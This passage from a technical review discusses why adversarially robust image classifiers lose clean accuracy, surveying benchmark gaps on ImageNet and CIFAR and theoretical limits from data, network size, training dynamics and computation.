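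Robust networks still generally have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, but the size of the gap depends on which networks are compared. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier has 91.0% clean accuracy, 12 points more than the leaderboard's most robust network. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, and one robust network did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary networks in that comparison used older training recipes, which makes the gap look smaller.

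On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the most robust network has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary network has 96.08% clean accuracy. Networks have not matched their success on CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten classes.

Some recent methods try to reduce the trade-off without larger networks or more data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) focuses on training images that an attacker can push into another class with a tenth of the usual perturbation radius. Standard adversarial training attacks these images at full strength. When the researchers weakened the attack on them, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

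Their full method also makes two variants of a training image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. It trains the network so that its output for a blend of the two attacked images matches the blend of its outputs for the two unattacked variants. This encourages the output to change gradually between them. The researchers report higher clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

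These tests used much smaller networks than the record-holding ones, so the method may help less at the largest scale. But the tests compare training procedures on the same data, so they are more direct evidence for step 5 of the argument from separation than any measurement of distances between images.

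## Theory on network size, data and training

Theorists have constructed artificial tasks in which a robust and accurate classifier exists, but finding it takes too many training images, too large a network or too much computing time. These tasks cannot refute steps 1 to 4 of the argument from separation, but they cast doubt on its practical reading, that better training methods will close the gap on photographs. How much doubt depends on how closely photographs resemble the artificial tasks.

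### A task that needs too much data

Prach and Lampert constructed a task in which each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary function φ maps them to a label, also +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a small δ, such as 0.01.

The sign of the last number always gives the right label, so perfect accuracy is easy. But an attacker who can change that number by δ can set it to zero, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the large numbers. One such classifier rounds each large number to +1 or −1 and applies φ, so no change smaller than 1 affects it. The classes are at least 2 apart, as the separation theorem requires.

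The learner doesn't know φ. Because φ is arbitrary, the label of one combination of large numbers gives no information about the label of any other.

1. For n training examples, let d be log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. There are then at least 64n combinations, so a new input repeats one from training with probability at most 1/64.
2. Assume that the learner is always right on repeated combinations.
3. On all others, once the attacker has erased the last number, the learner is right half the time, averaged over every possible φ.
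4. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 1/64 + 63/64 × 1/2, or about 50.8%.

With 50,000 examples, every learning method fails when inputs have as few as 23 numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which would give about 10^924 combinations to memorise.

This proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. But in the artificial task, similar inputs share a label no more often than dissimilar ones, whereas in photographs, large shapes and colours help to predict the label. If they didn't, no network could have reached 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

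### How much data is always enough

Prach and Lampert's guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification gives an upper bound on the data needed. Suppose some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to δ. Then

37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples give the nearest-neighbour classifier an average robust accuracy of at least 99%, though only against changes of up to δ/2. The brackets mean rounding up.

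The proof divides the cube of possible images into boxes with sides of length δ. Images of different classes are at least 2δ apart, so two images in the same box belong to the same class. A test image that shares its box with a training image is therefore at least δ closer to its own class than to any other, so changes of less than δ/2 cannot alter its label. On average, the share of test images whose box contains no training image is at most the number of boxes divided by 2.718n, where n is the number of training images. This bound is just under 1% when n is 37 times the number of boxes.

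For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, ⌈1/δ⌉ is 32 and the formula gives about 2 × 10^4,625 images. This covers changes of only 4/255. Covering 8/255 requires assuming a classifier that is robust at 16/255, which gives about 4 × 10^3,700 images.

These figures count boxes throughout the cube, almost all of which contain no photographs and need no training images. The intrinsic dimension is a better guide. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as CIFAR-10 grows, and estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 28. At that value, doubling the number of images shortens the typical distance by only 2.4%. Reducing it to an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images. That makes nearest-neighbour classification impractical, but neural networks learn far more than it does from 50,000 photographs.

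### More images and faint directions

Prach and Lampert tested how much data matters for real images by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained longer on smaller subsets to keep the total computation equal. The networks' scores provably change no faster than the image does. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is provably robust, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Each doubling of the data raised this accuracy by about 5 points, and it reached roughly 62% with all 50,000 images.

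At that rate, fewer than 10 million images would be enough to reach 100%. But the curve has to flatten before then, as it does on MNIST. The gains from generated images also shrank eventually unless the network was improved too. The true requirement is probably much larger than 10 million, but these curves give no evidence that it is as large as the enormous numbers in the theorems.

More computation on the same images helped much less. The networks had enough capacity to fit the training set. One simple design was provably robust on almost all training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius.

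In a second experiment, Prach and Lampert looked for a real counterpart to the tiny number in the artificial task. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of the components and trained new networks.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
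|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 of CIFAR-10 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone had 85% accuracy. The last 1,024 contain 0.02% of the variance, and training on them alone still gave 39% accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore has low-variance directions that help predict the label and that an attacker can easily overwrite.

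The resemblance to the artificial task is only partial, however. Removing the tiny number there would reduce accuracy from 100% to chance, while removing components 513 to 3,072 lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points. Most of the label information in the faint directions is evidently also available elsewhere in the image. Robust training lowers accuracy by much more than 3 points. When Prach and Lampert trained one network design with two settings of the same loss function, one version had 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, and the other had 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The faint directions probably explain only a small part of that drop in clean accuracy.

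### Robust learning without extra data

Two theorems from 2026 seem to contradict the claim that robustness needs more data. They use the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of classification rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If a class has VC dimension V and contains a perfect rule, ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to V divided by the acceptable error rate.

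*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently prove that the same order of magnitude of training examples is enough for robust learning. Their results apply to two-class problems in which some rule in the class is perfectly robust, for any set of changes the attacker may make. The best previous bound could grow exponentially with V. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate when no rule in the class is perfectly robust.

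These theorems are compatible with Prach and Lampert's. In the artificial task, a single rule (the sign of the last number) gives perfect accuracy, but the class of robust rules must include one for every φ, so its VC dimension is 2^(d−1). Robust learning needs the extra data because this class is richer. The open question for photographs is therefore how rich a class must be to contain a robust rule.

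Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data, each with the lowest possible robust error on its part, and take a majority vote. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that a single classifier trained this way can fail, even in a class with a VC dimension of 1. A vote helps because different classifiers can fail on different changes to a picture. If 100 classifiers each mislabel one altered version of a picture, and no two mislabel the same version, then none of them is robust on that picture, but the majority is right on every version.

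The vote can require many training runs. Montasser proves that for some classes, any method built on such runs needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 of them, or 2,047 for V = 10, however much data is available. The guarantees are also too weak for CIFAR-10. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that when each of n examples is left out of training in turn, the number of mistakes on them is at most 60V. With 50,000 examples, this bound is uninformative once V exceeds about 830, and V is likely far higher for networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers could still test the idea by comparing a vote among adversarially trained networks with a single network trained using the same total computation.

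Bubeck and colleagues had earlier obtained a bound under an assumption that is more realistic for photographs. If a neural generator can closely imitate the images of each class, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly in proportion to the generator's number of parameters times its number of layers. Generators can produce convincing CIFAR-10 images, but for one with 50 million parameters, the bound would be at least on the order of 50 million images, a thousand times the size of the training set.

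### How large a network must be

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Yang and colleagues. They accept that separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but ask how large a network must be to compute one.

Fitting the training images takes a relatively small network. If N training images from two classes, each with d pixel values, are at least 2ε apart, a network with about N × d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be robust on all of them at any radius below ε/2. For CIFAR-10, N × d is about 154 million. The requirement may be lower, since Yang and colleagues fitted the training and test images together with about 56 million parameters.

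New images can be much harder to classify robustly. Li and colleagues construct a task in which the first d − 1 of an image's d values place it on a grid with a spacing of at least 2ε. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label, and the last value is slightly above or below ½ depending on that label, so a flat cut at ½ separates the classes perfectly. But a small change to the image can erase this difference, so a robust network has to reproduce the arbitrary labels of the whole grid. At ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the grid has about 6 × 10^3,611 points. A network of moderate size can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, so for some of them its robust error stays above a fixed level. Avoiding this requires network size to grow exponentially with d.

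The theorem assumes arbitrary labels and images spread fairly evenly over the grid, neither of which fits photographs. Another of their theorems shows the problem with such assumptions. If one assumes only that classes are separated, even ordinary accuracy can require an exponentially large network. Since ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, photographs must have much helpful structure besides separation.

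Li and colleagues therefore also consider images that lie on a smooth surface with only k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. A network whose size is roughly exponential in k is then enough, though the hardest labellings still require exponential growth in k. Neither half of this result says much about CIFAR-10:

- Leaving out unknown constants, the lower bound on size is (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2). With k = 28, that is about 360 adjustable numbers, which is no obstacle.
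- The upper bound covers only attacks that keep the image on the surface, and an ordinary pixel attack can leave it.

Li and colleagues conjecture from their results that low robust accuracy on new images comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than weak algorithms. If so, step 5 of the argument from separation is wrong about the cause. Prach and Lampert's experiments count against the conjecture as an explanation of today's results, because their networks had more capacity than the available images required. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to matter once datasets are much larger.

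### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a milder requirement. Suppose that a model with p adjustable numbers fits n examples of dimension d so closely that it fits some of the random noise in their labels. Its Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output changes, must then be at least of the order of

√(nd / p).

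A model with nd adjustable numbers can be smooth, while one with a hundredth as many must be about ten times as steep.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any slowly changing function almost constant over most inputs, so a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² before one of them is likely to fit.

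Bubeck and Sellke estimate how large a network must be to be robust on real data, though they call their estimates highly speculative. They replace the number of pixel values with a smaller effective dimension. For ImageNet, they arrive at 10 to 100 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with an effective dimension of 28, gives 1.4 million for the 50,000 real images and 2.8 billion for 100 million generated images. The larger figure is about nine times the size of the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. Network size could therefore become a limit as researchers add data.

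The law does not contradict the separation theorem because it assumes label noise, meaning that the same image can occur with different labels. This cannot happen when classes are separated, and Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that without noise a smooth and perfect classifier could exist in a small family of models. The law may still apply to the mislabelled or ambiguous images in real datasets. It concerns smoothness and error on the training images, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the link to robust accuracy on new images as an open problem.

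*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

### Training that misses a robust network

Even when a small network could be robust on the training data, training may produce one that isn't. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir give a simple example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). There are 10,000 inputs, each a list of 10,000 numbers. Input i has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The first 5,000 inputs are labeled positive and the rest negative. Two different networks label every input correctly. Each has one unit per position, and it adds the outputs of the first 5,000 units and subtracts those of the rest.

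- In the robust network, unit j outputs x_j/50 − 1, or zero if that is negative. Small changes to the empty positions have no effect, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of about 50 to alter a label.
- In the fragile network, unit j outputs x_j/100, or zero if that is negative. Starting from a positive input, an attacker can raise each of the 5,000 negative positions by 0.04. Each change adds only 0.0004 to a unit's output, but together they move the total from +1 to −1. The ℓ2 size of the whole change is 2.8.

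Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on the training inputs, but the fragile one does so with smaller weights. Gradient training with the usual loss functions tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that for two-layer networks of any width, this tendency leads to fragile networks whenever the training inputs are few and nearly perpendicular. Adding or subtracting the same small change alters the label that such a network gives to every training input.

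The theorem's conditions exclude CIFAR-10. For inputs of 3,072 values, they allow at most 1,024 examples even if the inputs are perfectly perpendicular, and photographs are far from perpendicular. The effect also appeared in experiments outside these conditions. With up to 1,000 values per input and about 32,000 random inputs, a single small change altered the network's labels for at least 92% of the inputs, and making the network wider did not help. But these inputs had random labels, so the experiments are weak evidence about photographs.

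Of these theoretical results, this one supports step 5 most strongly, because the data and the network both permit robustness but the training procedure does not produce it. However, the result concerns ordinary training, so it may help explain why ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) finds that when a class is made up of several clusters, as "animal" might contain cats and birds, gradient descent learns an average of the clusters' features, which is easier to attack than the separate features. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers another explanation, that networks fit simple features first and neglect more complex robust ones.

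### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in which the obstacle is computing time, not data or network size. The inputs look like random noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions, the two classes occupy alternating bands with gaps between them. The bands are arranged so that simple statistics, such as the mean and variance, are the same for both classes. Each input also contains one extra number, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other.

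The additional number makes accuracy easy, but an attacker can overwrite it, so a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions. A learner could identify them from a number of examples proportional to d by trying every candidate, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with a power of d.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that any method that uses the data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many of them for the task, even if each is extremely precise. Such methods include the gradient methods that train neural networks. The proof does not cover every algorithm, though they believe the task is hard for all of them.

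The two classes overlap very slightly, so the separation theorem does not strictly apply, but a classifier with an exponentially small robust error exists. The task therefore shows that, even when the classes are almost perfectly separated, it may be too optimistic to assume that the right algorithm exists and simply hasn't been found yet.

It is unknown whether photographs are hard in this way. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and they note that nobody agrees on what the natural distribution of images is. Adversarial training, which relies on gradients, already succeeds on about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images, so the robust features of most of these photographs must be easier to find than the directions in the artificial task. The remaining quarter might depend on features that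 are much harder to find, or the training data might be insufficient, but no experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.
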